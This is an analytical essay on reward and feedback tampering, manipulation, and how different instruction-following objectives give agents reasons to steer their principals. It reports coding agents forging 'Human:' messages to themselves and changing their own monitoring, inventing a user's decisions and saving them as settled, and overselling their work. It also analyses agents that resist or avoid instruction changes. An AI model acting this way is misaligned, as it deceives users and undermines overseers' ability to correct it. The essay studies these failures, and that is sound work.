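Something similar happens by accident in real systems. In *Edward James Young's Shortform*, Young reported that the coding agent Claude Code sometimes wrote messages to itself that began with "Human:" and then acted on them. He and a colleague saw this while the agent was monitoring training runs on its own. Some messages told it to change how it monitored them, and it did. Another user described an invented message that approved saving some changes. When the user said they hadn't typed it, the agent agreed to disregard it.

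None of these messages clearly made the agent's work easier, and one commenter suspected a fault in the markers that separate a user's words from the model's. Another commenter on Young's post worried that the habit could lead an agent to imagine its user giving permission to skip a test, so that it would no longer have to choose between obeying and cheating.

A forged message is hard to classify because feedback is defined as data from the user, and a forged message doesn't come from the user. If the feedback node stands for whatever the reward model accepts as an instruction, forging an instruction is feedback tampering. If it stands for what the principal said, the forgery bypasses that node, and the agent is in effect writing its own reward function. The first reading fits the 2019 examples better. On either reading the agent isn't steering, because the principal's own instruction hasn't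 changed.

Editing a stored instruction raises the same difficulty. The robot's task file might be a log of what the principal said, which the reward model reads, or it might hold a setting the reward program uses. In a simple system, one line of text could be both. If the two are separate, recomputing the reward function from the log would undo a change to the setting but not a change to the log.

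*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, an analysis of 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, describes a case in which an agent forged a user's decisions and stored them. The user ran a planning procedure in which the agent was to interview them and save their decisions in a file that later agents would treat as settled. The tool for asking questions was broken, and sixteen questions in a row came back with empty answers. After each one, the agent named in its reasoning a specific choice that the user had supposedly made. It recorded these choices in the file as the user's decisions. The user was confused about why nobody had asked them anything, and the agent then admitted that it had made the answers up.

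The broken tool explains the empty answers but not the invented ones. Still, the analysis gives no sign that the agent chose answers to make its own work easier. The case resembles feedback tampering more in its effects than in its motive. Any later agent that read the file would have followed instructions that no principal gave, without having forged anything itself.

#### False reports of success

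Suppose the instruction remains "diamonds" and the robot reports a delivery it never made. If the reward function uses the report as its information about the world, this is RF-input tampering. If the principal reads the report and gives a good rating that trains the reward model, the false report has corrupted the feedback. It can even influence what the principal asks for next, since a principal who thinks they have their diamond will move on to something else, which may be easier.

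Everitt and colleagues give an example of RF-input tampering that could also count as feedback tampering. An agent that should have grabbed an object instead placed its hand so that it seemed, to a human observer, to be holding it. The experiment was about learning from human preferences, so what people thought they saw also shaped the data that trained the reward. The false impression affected the reward through a person's judgment, much as a lie about the supply of diamonds would.

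Coding agents often have the opportunity to make false reports. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a language model judged each session against written criteria, and a second model challenged the verdicts it had marked as severe. In SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions, 1.8% contained severe overselling, meaning that the agent gave the user a misleadingly good account of its work and either the conduct was blatant or the consequences were serious. These reports went to users, and the analysis doesn't trace whether any of them affected a reward, so the finding is evidence of misleading reports, which an agent could use for either kind of tampering, but not of tampering itself.

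#### Feedback without any instruction

The feedback category is wider than steering, because an agent can influence the data that trains its reward without changing what anyone asks for. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, studied this in a common training method that uses comparisons between a language model's own answers. They first trained a small model so that its better answers tended to contain the word "AI" and its worse ones didn't. GPT-4.1 stood in for human raters and chose the more helpful and harmless answers.

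The raters' choices showed which answer was better but not why, so the reward model learned to favour the word "AI" along with quality. After reinforcement learning, the share of answers containing "AI" rose from 19% to 100%. Yet when two answers were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without "AI" 79% of the time. The word also stopped becoming more common when Hahm and colleagues broke the link between it and quality.

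In this experiment, the model's outputs affect the preference data, which then affects the reward, and this is the feedback path. But the researchers built the link between quality and the word into the model, so the experiment shows a weakness in the training method, not a plan by the model to exploit it. The raters also accurately answered the question they were asked. That resembles what Everitt and Hutter called misleading data, whereas a leading question gets the principal to say something false about what they want.

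#### Gaming a vague instruction

If the principal asks for "stones" and the robot brings rocks, knowing that the principal probably meant diamonds, it is gaming a reward function that is too loose, as the elevator did when its designers forgot to count travel time. This isn't tampering, because the robot didn't influence the instruction, the record of it or the report of the delivery. If it had earlier told the principal that there was no need to be specific, that remark would be feedback tampering, and bringing the rocks would still be gaming.

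An agent can seek out an easier task without touching its feedback. Everitt and colleagues mention an agent that learned to play the video game *Road Runner* and preferred to get killed at the end of the first level, because surviving would have taken it to the harder second level. They class this as gaming. Its motive was much like that of the robot that asks for rocks, but the level came from the game and not from anything a user said. If a person had been choosing the level and the agent had talked them into the first one, it would have been steering.

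## When influence on an instruction is improper

The classification of the robot's tricks assumed that each one influenced the principal improperly. But a good assistant also changes what people ask for. It may ask what they mean, warn them that a job probably can't be done, or suggest an easier way to get the same result, and doing so will often leave it with less work.

A causal diagram can't separate this kind of help from tampering, because an honest warning and a leading question both affect the reward through the instruction. Removing that path would prevent both, and would also stop the robot from asking what its principal wants. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) treat such a path as an incentive, one of four features they use to characterize manipulation, along with intent, covertness and harm. They point out that a system may have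 an incentive to manipulate and never act on it, and that an untrained system could in principle manipulate someone by chance. In *REALab*, a paper on a simulator for studying tampering, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) also found tampering hard to define precisely, even though people have clear intuitions about particular cases.

Here are four cases for testing a definition. In each, the principal would have answered "diamonds" to a neutral question, but says "rocks" instead.

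1. **Warning.** The robot truthfully says that a search for diamonds succeeds only one time in four, and the principal settles for rocks.
2. **Selective list.** The principal asks what there is to collect. The robot lists rocks, gravel and sand, which are all there, and leaves out diamonds.
3. **Leading question.** The robot asks, "You'd like rocks, wouldn't you?" and the principal goes along with it.
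4. **Persuasion.** The robot makes an honest case for rocks and holds nothing back. The principal ends up really wanting rocks.

Five possible criteria for improper influence give different verdicts.

| Influence is improper if it... | Warning | Selective list | Leading question | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| breaks a condition the principal relies on | proper | improper if they relied on a full list | improper if they relied on neutral wording | depends on whether they wanted advice |
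| changes what they would have said under a neutral policy | improper, unless the neutral policy also warns | improper | improper | improper |
| deceives them or bypasses their reasoning | proper | improper only if hidden omissions count | disputed | proper |
| aims at an easy instruction | depends on the robot's reason | depends on the robot's reason | depends on the robot's reason | depends on the robot's reason |
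| lacks their endorsement afterwards | proper | proper until they hear about the diamonds | improper if they regret the answer | proper |

### What the principal relies on

Everitt and colleagues define tampering by the conditions under which the user expects the reward function to be correct. For an instruction, those conditions would include whatever the principal relies on when deciding what to ask for. Someone who asks what there is to collect presumably relies on the robot to mention diamonds, so the selective list is improper. The warning violates no such condition, and if anything, the robot would violate one by keeping quiet about the odds.

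What people rely on also depends on who is talking to them. *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* (Breakey, 2023) describes several ways a listener can come to expect a one-sided case. Courts tell jurors that they won't hear certain kinds of evidence. Listeners know what job salespeople and politicians have to do, and people in a bitter quarrel plainly aren't trying to help each other. Nobody expects a science teacher to bring up conspiracy theories. Likewise, the robot's list would mislead fewer people if the robot worked for a gravel merchant.

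In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that advances a position and tries to influence users. Many wanted it to leave the decision to the human or to be impartial. For people like these, the leading question would break a condition, and the persuasion probably would too. It's harder to say what the other 82% would be relying on.

This criterion works badly when people expect very little. If every assistant steered its users and everybody knew it, steering would break no condition and would count as proper. Many principals have also never thought about how a robot should word its questions. Breakey partly deals with this by requiring a compelling reason to expect omissions, so a vague or mixed expectation doesn't excuse them. That protects a principal who has no expectations, but not one who has learned to expect steering.

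### What the principal would have said otherwise

Another approach is to compare the instruction with what the principal would have asked for if the robot had followed a neutral policy. Everitt and colleagues use a comparison of this kind in one of their agent designs. The agent optimizes the reward function that would have resulted from a fixed safe policy, which may be a good indication of what a user wants without manipulation. As a criterion, this would make the robot's policy *p* improper if, for some instruction *i*,

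P(*i* | *p*) ≠ P(*i* | *p*₀)

where *p*₀ is the neutral policy.

In all four cases the instruction changes from "diamonds" to "rocks", so all four are improper by the criterion, including the warning. The designer can make the warning proper by including it in the neutral policy, so that under *p*₀ the agent states the odds before asking. But then the designer has decided that warnings are proper before applying the criterion, and also has to decide whether persuasion is proper.

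Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, acknowledge that someone has to choose the baseline. They propose limits on how far and how fast a system may move a person's preferences away from where a baseline policy would have left them. The baseline might be minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor for a teaching system. Limiting the size of the change creates another problem for instructions, because if the principal only slightly prefers diamonds, a very small push is enough to make them say "rocks".

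Even a simple question is hard to make neutral, since the robot has to name either rocks or diamonds first. Some defenders of nudges, which are subtle influences meant to improve people's choices, argue that if some framing is unavoidable, choosing one deliberately isn't manipulative. For example, a surgeon has to describe an operation as having a 90% survival rate or a 10% fatality rate, and patients may be more willing to have it when they hear the survival rate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) replies that a man on a crowded subway train can't avoid bumping into people, but this doesn't entitle him to bump a rival for a job out of the door.

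A robot could at least name its options in random order, but that wouldn't help it decide whether to mention how long the last diamond took.

The comparison also misses some attempts at steering. If the principal was going to ask for rocks anyway, a leading question doesn't change the instruction and so counts as proper. The robot may then use the same question on someone who wants diamonds.

### Deception and hidden influence

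Philosophers often explain what is wrong with manipulation by how it affects someone's thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts most accounts into three groups, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure. The robot's promise of a luxurious afterlife was trickery. The four cases here are harder because the robot says nothing false.

The warning and the persuasion influence the principal by giving them reasons, so neither is improper. The selective list is a harder case. Every item on it is true, and the principal reasons sensibly from it to "rocks", but they don't know that anything is missing. This makes the list manipulative on Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's account, which defines manipulation as influence that a person isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of.

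Breakey considers a similar omission. Anna is arguing for a strongly pro-choice position on abortion, and she avoids telling Bob certain facts about fetal development. The facts are true, but she thinks they would lead him to the wrong conclusion. Breakey calls this "rational manipulation", and it requires five things:

- Anna is trying to persuade Bob of something.
- She sincerely believes it and thinks it rationally justified.
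- She knows a true fact that he might take as evidence against it.
- She deliberately leaves the fact out because it might mislead him.
- He has no compelling reason to expect her to do this.

The robot's list doesn't fit the definition exactly, because the robot isn't worried that hearing about diamonds would mislead its principal, which makes its omission harder to excuse than Anna's. Breakey also allows a speaker with limited time to focus on the most important points, so the robot needn't list every mineral in the area.

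Breakey's "sunlight test" is more useful here. A practice fails this test if it works only without the other person's understanding and consent. The warning passes, since it would work just as well if the robot explained that the principal might prefer an easier job. The list fails because the robot can't announce that it has left out diamonds and still benefit from the omission. The leading question would probably be much less effective if the robot explained the wording. The persuasion passes if the principal would still be convinced after hearing that rocks are also easier for the robot.

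However, pressure can also work openly. A robot that asks every five minutes whether its principal would settle for rocks hides nothing and may well get its way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this objection to hidden-influence accounts with the example of a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone. A definition could simply list "trickery or pressure", but that wouldn't explain what the two have in common. Massimo Renzo suggests that a manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond to the reasons they have. This might cover both trickery and pressure, but we would first need to know which reasons count.

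Another option is to judge influence by its effect on the principal's beliefs. Kanwal and Tran would require that factual error in the beliefs behind a person's preferences not increase, on average, from one step to the next. The selective list breaks this rule if the principal thinks it is complete. The leading question easily satisfies the rule because it gives the principal no information about rocks or diamonds.

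Hidden influence is also hard to measure. Carroll, Chan and colleagues note that people can be mistaken about how a system works, and that asking them whether it changed their behaviour may prompt them to say yes.

### The agent's purpose

Asking why the robot spoke might seem simpler. Carroll, Chan and colleagues review definitions of intent, including one by Ashton. Under Ashton's definition, a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it. This definition doesn't require the system to be conscious.

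But a reward-maximizing robot that gives an honest warning can meet all these conditions. It could have kept quiet, it hears the principal's reply, it foresees that the reply will be "rocks", and it gains from an easier job. A robot that learned to ask leading questions by imitating salespeople, however, might not foresee their effect, and so wouldn't intend it. Judging by purpose can therefore make a useful warning count as improper and a harmful question as proper. Marcia Baron's view of human manipulators would cover some of the careless cases, because she thinks manipulators need only aim at a result and be reckless about how they get it.

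Some accounts of trickery also depend on what the manipulator thinks. *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes the most influential one, under which a manipulator tries to make someone violate what the manipulator takes to be norms of belief, desire or emotion. The paper accepts that this account explains many standard cases but argues that it fails in the most important ones. The account is also harder to apply to an AI, because a system that has only learned which remarks earn reward may have no view about norms.

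Purpose becomes a more useful criterion if we test a pattern of behaviour. Suppose the odds of finding rocks and diamonds stay the same, but the robot earns the same reward whichever job it gets. A robot that warns people for their benefit will still warn them, while one that does it to get easier work will have no reason to continue. In ordinary use, designers could check whether the robot also volunteers facts that make its work harder, such as telling someone who has asked for rocks that there are diamonds nearby.

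A robot could fail this test of its purpose even if every warning it had given was true. Failing would be a good reason to distrust the robot in future, but a weak reason to discard an instruction that its principal gave after hearing accurate odds.

### Endorsement afterwards

Influence may seem acceptable if the principal looks back and is happy with it. The warning will usually pass this test. The selective list will pass only until the principal learns about the diamonds, so for the test to be fair, the principal would have to know about the omission before judging. If the principal regrets their answer to the leading question, the test correctly identifies the question as improper influence.

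Persuasion is the difficult case because the robot has already persuaded the person who gives the endorsement. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. But the assistant has learned to maximize her future satisfaction, so it soothes her worries about her health and supports her unhealthy eating. Alice ends up truly satisfied, though her earlier self might have been horrified.

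Relying on the earlier self's preferences also has problems. Kumar and colleagues define the true reward for a personal assistant by the user's idealized preferences before any manipulation. This definition works when the assistant gets someone hooked on addictive games to make their preferences easier to satisfy. But to apply it to the rocks example, we would already have to know whether the robot's honest persuasion was manipulation.

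### A model in which preferences change

The 2021 model of reward tampering has a fixed intended reward function, Θ\*. If the robot can change what its principal really wants, there may be more than one candidate. To study this problem, Carroll, Foote and colleagues introduce the dynamic reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP:

M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R*θ*⟩

S is the set of world states, A is the set of actions, and Θ is the set of the person's possible cognitive states. A cognitive state *θ* includes anything that affects how the person evaluates what happens, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each *θ* has its own reward function, R*θ*. The transition function T(*s*′, *θ*′ | *s*, *θ*, *a*) gives the probability that action *a* takes the world from *s* to *s*′ and the person from *θ* to *θ*′.

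A policy influences the person if it changes the probabilities of their future cognitive states from what they would have been had the AI done nothing. If no single policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have, the DR-MDP is "normatively ambiguous", and someone has to decide which reward functions count.

The persuasion case is ambiguous in this way. Suppose the robot has two actions left. Persuading the principal takes one of them, always works, and is permanent. As before, a search for diamonds succeeds a quarter of the time and a search for rocks always succeeds. The principal starts as a diamond-lover, who values a diamond at +1 and a rock at −1. Persuasion turns them into a rock-lover, with the opposite values.

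| Plan | Value to the diamond-lover | Value to the rock-lover |
|---|---|---|
| Search for diamonds twice | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Persuade, then fetch a rock | −1 | 1 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

Carroll, Foote and colleagues compare eight notions of alignment, each with a different answer to whose evaluation counts. The third column below applies these notions to the rocks, assuming that the principal would have kept wanting diamonds without the robot's influence.

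| Notion | Whose evaluation counts | What the robot does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | the person's at each moment | persuades | often rewards influence |
| Final reward | the person's at the end | persuades | ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | the person's at the start | looks for diamonds | can lock in old preferences |
| Natural shifts reward | the person's as it would have developed without the AI | looks for diamonds | gives up on improving on that development |
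| Constrained real-time reward | the person's at each moment, with no influence allowed | looks for diamonds | may permit little besides inaction |
| Myopic reward | the person's now, for the next step only | looks for diamonds | can't plan, and may still influence people |
| Privileged reward | one chosen in advance as correct | looks for diamonds or fetches rocks, depending on the choice | someone has to make the choice |
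| ParetoUD | every one the person could come to have | nothing better than inaction | may permit only inaction |

Under final reward, the robot could even fetch the rock first and persuade the person afterwards, since only the rock-lover's evaluation counts. If the designers privilege the rock-lover, the robot fetches two rocks for someone who wants diamonds, without trying to persuade them.

ParetoUD, short for Pareto-efficient and unambiguously desirable, accepts a policy only if it scores at least as well as inaction under every possible reward function. It then rules out any policy that another acceptable policy beats under at least one reward function and does no worse than under any other. In this example, the diamond-lover and the rock-lover disagree about everything the robot could bring. The robot can't even search for the diamonds its principal asked for, because the principal might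 become a rock-lover, who would object.

#### Why none of the eight is safe and useful everywhere

Several of the notions give the answer the original principal would like in the persuasion case but give bad results in other cases. Carroll, Foote and colleagues describe Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would be unhappy as one. An AI that follows his initial preferences encourages him to write poetry, and he comes to hate the life he has chosen. An AI that follows the preferences he would have had without it produces the same result. A myopic recommender, which looks only at the next click, can favour clickbait that leaves users disillusioned.

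Real-time reward fails for Bob, whom an AI can turn into a conspiracy theorist. He rates the first dose of conspiracy content at −100, but once converted he rates each further dose at +100, so converting him is the best policy by this measure if the AI plans more than two steps ahead. The paper also proves a general result for deterministic settings where a person has two possible cognitive states and can't return to the first after leaving it. If the second state allows a higher average reward, maximizing real-time reward over a long enough period always leads to influence. Steering likewise becomes worthwhile when the robot has enough actions left.

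Carroll, Foote and colleagues conclude that all eight notions either risk undesirable influence or are impractically risk-averse. Their toy examples prove that these failures can happen, but don't show how often they would happen with real people. Carroll, Foote and colleagues also assume that the designers know every possible reward function and how people move between them, and even then the designers would still have to choose between the reward functions.

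The numbers aren't enough to make the choice either. In another example, an AI trainer nudges Diana to exercise when she is tired and doesn't want to be nudged. Once energized, she is glad it did. Her DR-MDP is mathematically identical to Bob's, but many people would approve of a nudge towards exercise and object to a push towards conspiracy theories. Similarly, the robot could turn its principal into a rock-lover with good arguments or with a story about the afterlife, and the tables above would be the same.

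The model also treats the honest warning too much like persuasion. A cognitive state includes beliefs, so a warning that changes the principal's estimate of the odds can count as influence, and a ban on all influence would forbid it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues agree that treating a change of belief as a change of reward function seems strange, but they think the two will be difficult to separate in practice because methods for learning what people want tend to pick up both.

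#### What kind of change it was

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) distinguishes between learning and a genuine change in values. If the principal asked for diamonds because they wrongly thought diamonds would be better for building a wall, the robot's arguments may have helped them discover what they wanted all along. We could then ask what they would choose if they knew all the relevant facts. But if they came to like rocks, the new preference is no better informed than the old one, and more facts won't settle which should count. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) similarly argues that designers need to understand how a preference changed before deciding whether an AI should follow the change. An instruction log that records "diamonds" on Monday and "rocks" on Tuesday doesn't show how the preference changed.

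Kanwal and Tran think ParetoUD is too conservative to be much use, since inaction always satisfies it. They would let a system try to improve a person's well-being, provided it keeps its influence bounded, avoids making the person's factual beliefs less accurate, and leaves them with a result they endorse at the end. It would also have to avoid setting their short-term wants against their deeper values, and keep their options open when it is unsure what they want.

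This combination handles some cases better than any single criterion. A thorough lie might win the principal's endorsement, but it would break the rule about beliefs. The honest argument for rocks satisfies both requirements, so whether it is improper may depend on the limit on influence. Kanwal and Tran leave the size of that limit open and acknowledge that their constraints reflect normative choices.

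When the persuasion is honest, the most practical question is whether the principal wants an assistant that argues with them about what to want. Carroll, Foote and colleagues note that their model has no direct way to represent preferences about being influenced, and suggest that adding them might help to capture which influence is legitimate. Someone other than the robot should word the question, and the principal could answer it before the robot starts making its case, while their original wants are still intact.

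## Which instruction-following objectives make steering pay

A designer can weaken the incentive to steer without first deciding which influences are improper, because the incentive depends on exactly what the robot maximizes. "Follow the principal's instructions" could mean any of at least five objectives. The table gives each objective's formula and its scores for the two plans from the earlier example. In that example, the principal has asked for diamonds and the robot has two actions left. It can either search for diamonds twice, or ask a leading question and then fetch a rock.

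| Objective | What the robot adds up | Type of agent | Obey | Steer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfy whatever instruction is in force at each step | R(S*ₜ*; Θ*ₜ*) | standard RL | 0.5 | 1 |
| Satisfy the instruction in force now | R(S*ₜ*; Θ*ₖ*) | current-RF | 0.5 | 0 |
| Satisfy the wish behind the instructions | R(S*ₜ*; Θ\*) | direct learning | 0.5 | 0 |
| Satisfy what the principal would have asked for under a safe policy | R(S*ₜ*; Θ̃*ₜ*) | counterfactual RF | 0.5 | 0 |
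| Satisfy as many instructions as possible | 1 for each satisfied instruction | standard RL with a tally | 0.44 | 1 |

*k* is the current step, and *t* runs over the remaining steps. Θ̃*ₜ* is the reward parameter that would have applied at step *t* if the robot had followed a harmless fixed policy, such as standing near the principal and saying nothing.

The steering plan always ends with one rock, which is worth 1 only if the robot scores it by the instruction that its leading question produced. The rock is worth 0 if the robot scores it by the principal's earlier instruction, by what the principal really wants, or by what the principal would have said if the robot had kept quiet. Everitt and colleagues get the same scores for the first four objectives in their 2019 appendix, where the robot consults a fool instead of asking its principal a leading question.

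The last objective treats an instruction as satisfied once the robot brings one item. The obedient plan then scores 1 − 0.75², or about 0.44, because a second diamond adds nothing. This objective also gives the robot a new reason to influence its principal, to get more instructions. A standard RL robot that earns reward for every rock needs to steer only once, but a robot that counts instructions needs a new instruction for each rock. It satisfies one every two actions by alternating between asking a leading question and bringing a rock. If it asked neutrally and the principal always wanted diamonds, each instruction would take five actions on average, one to ask and four to search. The robot would also score higher with a hundred orders for one rock each than with one order for a hundred rocks. Designers could score the share of instructions satisfied instead, but then a robot with a perfect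 record would have a reason to avoid any new order that it might fail.

### Serving the current instruction

Everitt and colleagues trace the second objective, current-RF optimization, to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who was designing agents that could rewrite any part of their own code. His agents simulate where each plan would lead and score the results with their current reward function. This removes the incentive to steer because the agent scores plans by the instruction the principal has already given, which a leading question can't change.

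A current-RF robot still obeys new instructions. When one arrives, the robot replans to follow it, so its behaviour can be inconsistent over time. For example, it might push rocks into the goal area for several steps and then push them out again to make room for diamonds. A TI-considering robot (TI stands for time inconsistency) takes such changes into account when it plans. A TI-ignoring robot plans as if it will follow its present instruction until the end, even though it will switch if the principal gives a new one.

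The difference matters when the principal is about to change the instruction. Suppose the robot has two actions left and foresees that the principal will call out a new request after the first. It can work equally well within earshot or out of earshot.

| Agent | Rocks, then diamonds: miss the message | Rocks, then diamonds: hear it | Diamonds, then rocks: miss the message | Diamonds, then rocks: hear it |
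|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RL | 2 | 1.25 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| TI-considering | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| TI-ignoring | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the current instruction is "rocks", the TI-considering robot can fetch two rocks by missing the message. If it hears the message, it will use its second action to look for diamonds, which has no value under the current instruction, so it has a reason to avoid hearing it. The TI-ignoring robot expects to fetch two rocks either way, so it is indifferent.

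The last two columns show that the TI-considering robot also avoids the switch from diamonds to rocks, even though rocks would be easier, so it isn't seeking easy work. The standard RL robot welcomes that switch. A TI-considering robot might even ask, "You still want diamonds, don't you?" That question could be feedback tampering, but it would be the opposite of steering, because it keeps the robot in the harder job.

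#### Why the current instruction becomes worth preserving

Everitt and colleagues analyze a TI-considering agent as a series of agents, one for each step, each with its own objective. The relevant path in their diagram is:

action now → next reward function → next action → next state → reward under the present function

The robot can change what it will do later by influencing which instruction it will have at that point. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that agents would want to preserve their objectives for this reason. Everitt and colleagues claim that, under their assumptions, the only instrumental goal a TI-considering agent may have for its reward function is to preserve it.

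Preservation in their sense requires only that whatever is best under the new reward function was also among the best options under the old one, so the wording of the instruction can change. For example, a robot told to bring rocks has no reason to resist a new order for grey rocks if grey rocks are just as easy to get.

A system that scores future outcomes by a person's early preferences can also have a reason to stop that person from changing. Carroll, Foote and colleagues describe a cooking game in which a player at first cares only about delivering plates, but comes to enjoy any task more after doing it. A robot partner that scores everything by the player's initial preference has a reason to block the player from putting an onion in a pot, even when adding the onion would raise the team's score, because the player might start to like handling onions. Asking about the player's preferences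 again later might not correct this, because a player whom the robot has kept from changing may repeat the old answer.

#### The cost of ignoring future changes

TI-ignoring agents avoid the preservation problem. Everitt and colleagues claim that such an agent has no instrumental goal to influence its reward function, a stronger result than they get for any other design. The idea came from work by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong on agents that people can safely interrupt.

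A TI-ignoring robot has no reason to avoid its principal, but it also has no reason to meet them. If the route past the principal takes one more action than the alternative, a robot with two actions left scores that route at 1 instead of 2, so it takes the shorter route and misses the message. For the same reason, it would let a radio battery run down if changing it took time away from collecting rocks.

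In the paper's grid, the optimal TI-ignoring robot does visit the user, receives the correction and gathers diamonds. But the layout favors this visit. The user stands right next to the robot's starting square, on the way to the rocks and diamonds, and a wall blocks the other side, so going around the user would take longer. If the user were in a far corner, the same robot would have no reason to visit.

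A TI-ignoring robot also does not prepare for a change it can predict. If the principal is likely to ask for diamonds tomorrow, the robot may still bury the diamonds under today's rocks. Everitt and colleagues count this as a disadvantage compared with agents that learn what the user wants, which can plan for several possible reward functions and may take more care to avoid side effects.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes a way to break the indifference. Each action has two versions, one that accepts updates to the goal and one that rejects them. Both versions get the value the rejecting version would have under the original goal, and the accepting version also gets a small constant bonus δ. A robot ordered to bring rocks would score 2 for rejecting the switch to diamonds and 2 + δ for accepting it. The new objective ignores later rewards, so the robot can't gain by arranging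 extra updates to collect more bonuses.

This gives the robot a reason to accept an update, but not to seek one. It can set itself to accept updates on either route, and it gets the same bonus on both. The robot still does better on the short route because it can fetch more rocks that way.

#### Assumptions and choices

In their claims about both kinds of current-RF agent, Everitt and colleagues assume that the reward function is private, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's own actions. They also assume that rewards depend on the state of the world and not on later reward functions. For TI-considering agents, they further assume that the reward function carries no information about how the world will develop.

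If these assumptions fail, the agent may have other reasons to tamper. It might give itself a more cooperative reward function to convince others that it will cooperate. A TI-considering agent might change its reward function because the user's reaction would reveal something useful. A spoken instruction fits these assumptions less well than a program on a computer does.

Everitt and colleagues think the choice between the two forms depends on whether it is more important to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it. A TI-considering robot asked to collect rocks would protect that request from a stranger shouting "diamonds", but also from the principal changing their mind.

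Designers may make this choice without realizing it. SARSA, a standard RL algorithm, estimates an action's value from what the agent actually does next, and Everitt and colleagues suggest that some variants may naturally be TI-considering. Q-learning, another standard algorithm, assumes the agent will next take the action it currently estimates to be best, and may naturally be TI-ignoring.

Current-RF optimization also needs a current instruction. Before the principal has asked for anything, the reward function might assign zero to every outcome. The robot would then have no reason to ask any question, leading or neutral. If the designers gave the robot a default task, a TI-considering robot would have a reason to prevent the principal's first instruction from replacing that task.

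### Treating instructions as evidence

A direct learning agent tries to satisfy a fixed underlying wish, Θ\*, so what the user says matters to it only as evidence.

Suppose the principal hasn't said anything yet, and the robot thinks they are equally likely to want rocks or diamonds. It scores 1 for each item the principal wants and 0 for anything else, and searches succeed as often as before. If the robot fetches rocks without asking, it expects to score 0.5 per action. A neutral question takes one action, but then the robot knows which job to do. It expects to score 1 per action if the answer is "rocks" and 0.25 if the answer is "diamonds", or 0.625 on average. A leading question takes one action and tells it nothing. With *n* actions left, the expected scores are:

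- fetch rocks without asking: 0.5*n*
- ask neutrally, then do what the principal wants: 0.625(*n* − 1)
- ask a leading question, then fetch rocks: 0.5(*n* − 1)

The leading question always scores less than not asking. The neutral question becomes worthwhile when *n* is greater than 5.

Difficulty still affects what this robot does. If it has one action left and no time to ask, it will fetch a rock even if it thinks the principal is three times as likely to want a diamond. The rock has a 25% chance of being what the principal wants, while searching for a diamond has only a 19% chance of satisfying them (0.75 × 0.25). This isn't steering, because the robot hasn't influenced what anyone says, but that distinction may matter little to a principal who keeps getting rocks. Giving unwanted rocks a negative score would reduce the problem.

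Everitt and colleagues claim that the only instrumental goal a direct learning agent may have for the user's data is to make it more informative about the intended reward function. This claim depends on assumptions like those for current-RF agents: the user's data affects the world only through the agent's actions, doesn't help predict how the world will develop, and doesn't enter the reward directly.

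The claim also requires the agent to anticipate what it will learn. Everitt and colleagues warn that a programmer who has the robot form its best guess about the wish and score every plan by that guess would produce a TI-ignoring agent by mistake. In the example above, such a robot would never ask a neutral question, however many actions it had left, because it wouldn't expect the answer to change how it scored plans.

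#### When the model of the principal is wrong

To interpret an answer, the robot needs a likelihood function, which gives the probability of each answer for each possible wish and situation. In the 2019 example, direct learning gives the right result partly because the designers supply a likelihood function that correctly treats the fool's answers as uninformative.

The designers have to specify this function, because the robot never observes users' wishes and so can't learn it by comparing their answers with those wishes. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who developed a version of direct learning called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, suggested deriving the function from the assumption that users act more or less rationally to get the task done. Everitt and colleagues object that this assumption doesn't describe data the agent has tampered with. If someone asks for rocks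 because a robot has promised them a luxurious afterlife, their request isn't just a slightly noisy choice between rocks and diamonds.

Suppose the designers assume that people always say what they want, however the robot words the question. If the robot relied on this assumption for everything, it would expect an honest answer to either question, so it would have no reason to prefer the leading one. It could still ask the leading question by chance, hear "rocks", and bring rocks to someone who wanted diamonds, completely confident that they wanted rocks.

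The robot again has a reason to steer if it predicts answers in one way and interprets them in another. For example, it might learn from experience that the leading question always gets the answer "rocks", while the designers' likelihood function still treats that answer as honest. The robot can then predict that asking the question will make it certain that the principal wants rocks, so every later rock will count in full. It expects *n* − 1 from the leading question, compared with 0.625(*n* − 1) from the neutral one and 0.5*n* from not asking. Steering is therefore its best plan whenever more than two actions are left.

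The opposite error makes the robot too suspicious. If its likelihood function leads it to treat a sudden change of request as noise, it may carry on with rocks after the principal has clearly and sincerely asked for diamonds. Ignoring the change is right if it really is a mistake, but the robot can only use its likelihood function to judge whether it is.

### Learning that the agent can't influence

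A robot that is a consistent direct learner can't expect a question to move its beliefs in a direction it chooses. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike et al., 2020) formalizes this idea as two properties. Its example is a child who asks a parent what career to pursue and will adopt whatever reward function the first answer recommends. Becoming a banker earns 10 under the banker's reward function, and becoming a doctor earns 1 under the doctor's.

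A learning process is uninfluenceable if it amounts to finding out facts about the environment that already determine the reward function. Formally, there must be some fixed rule P(R | *e*), giving the probability of reward function R in environment *e*, such that after any complete history *h* of actions and observations

P(R | *h*) = Σ*ₑ* P(R | *e*) × P(*e* | *h*)

The agent's actions can affect how much it learns about *e*, but not which reward function goes with *e*. Unriggability is a weaker property. It means that the reward function the agent expects to end up with, on average, is the same whatever policy it follows.

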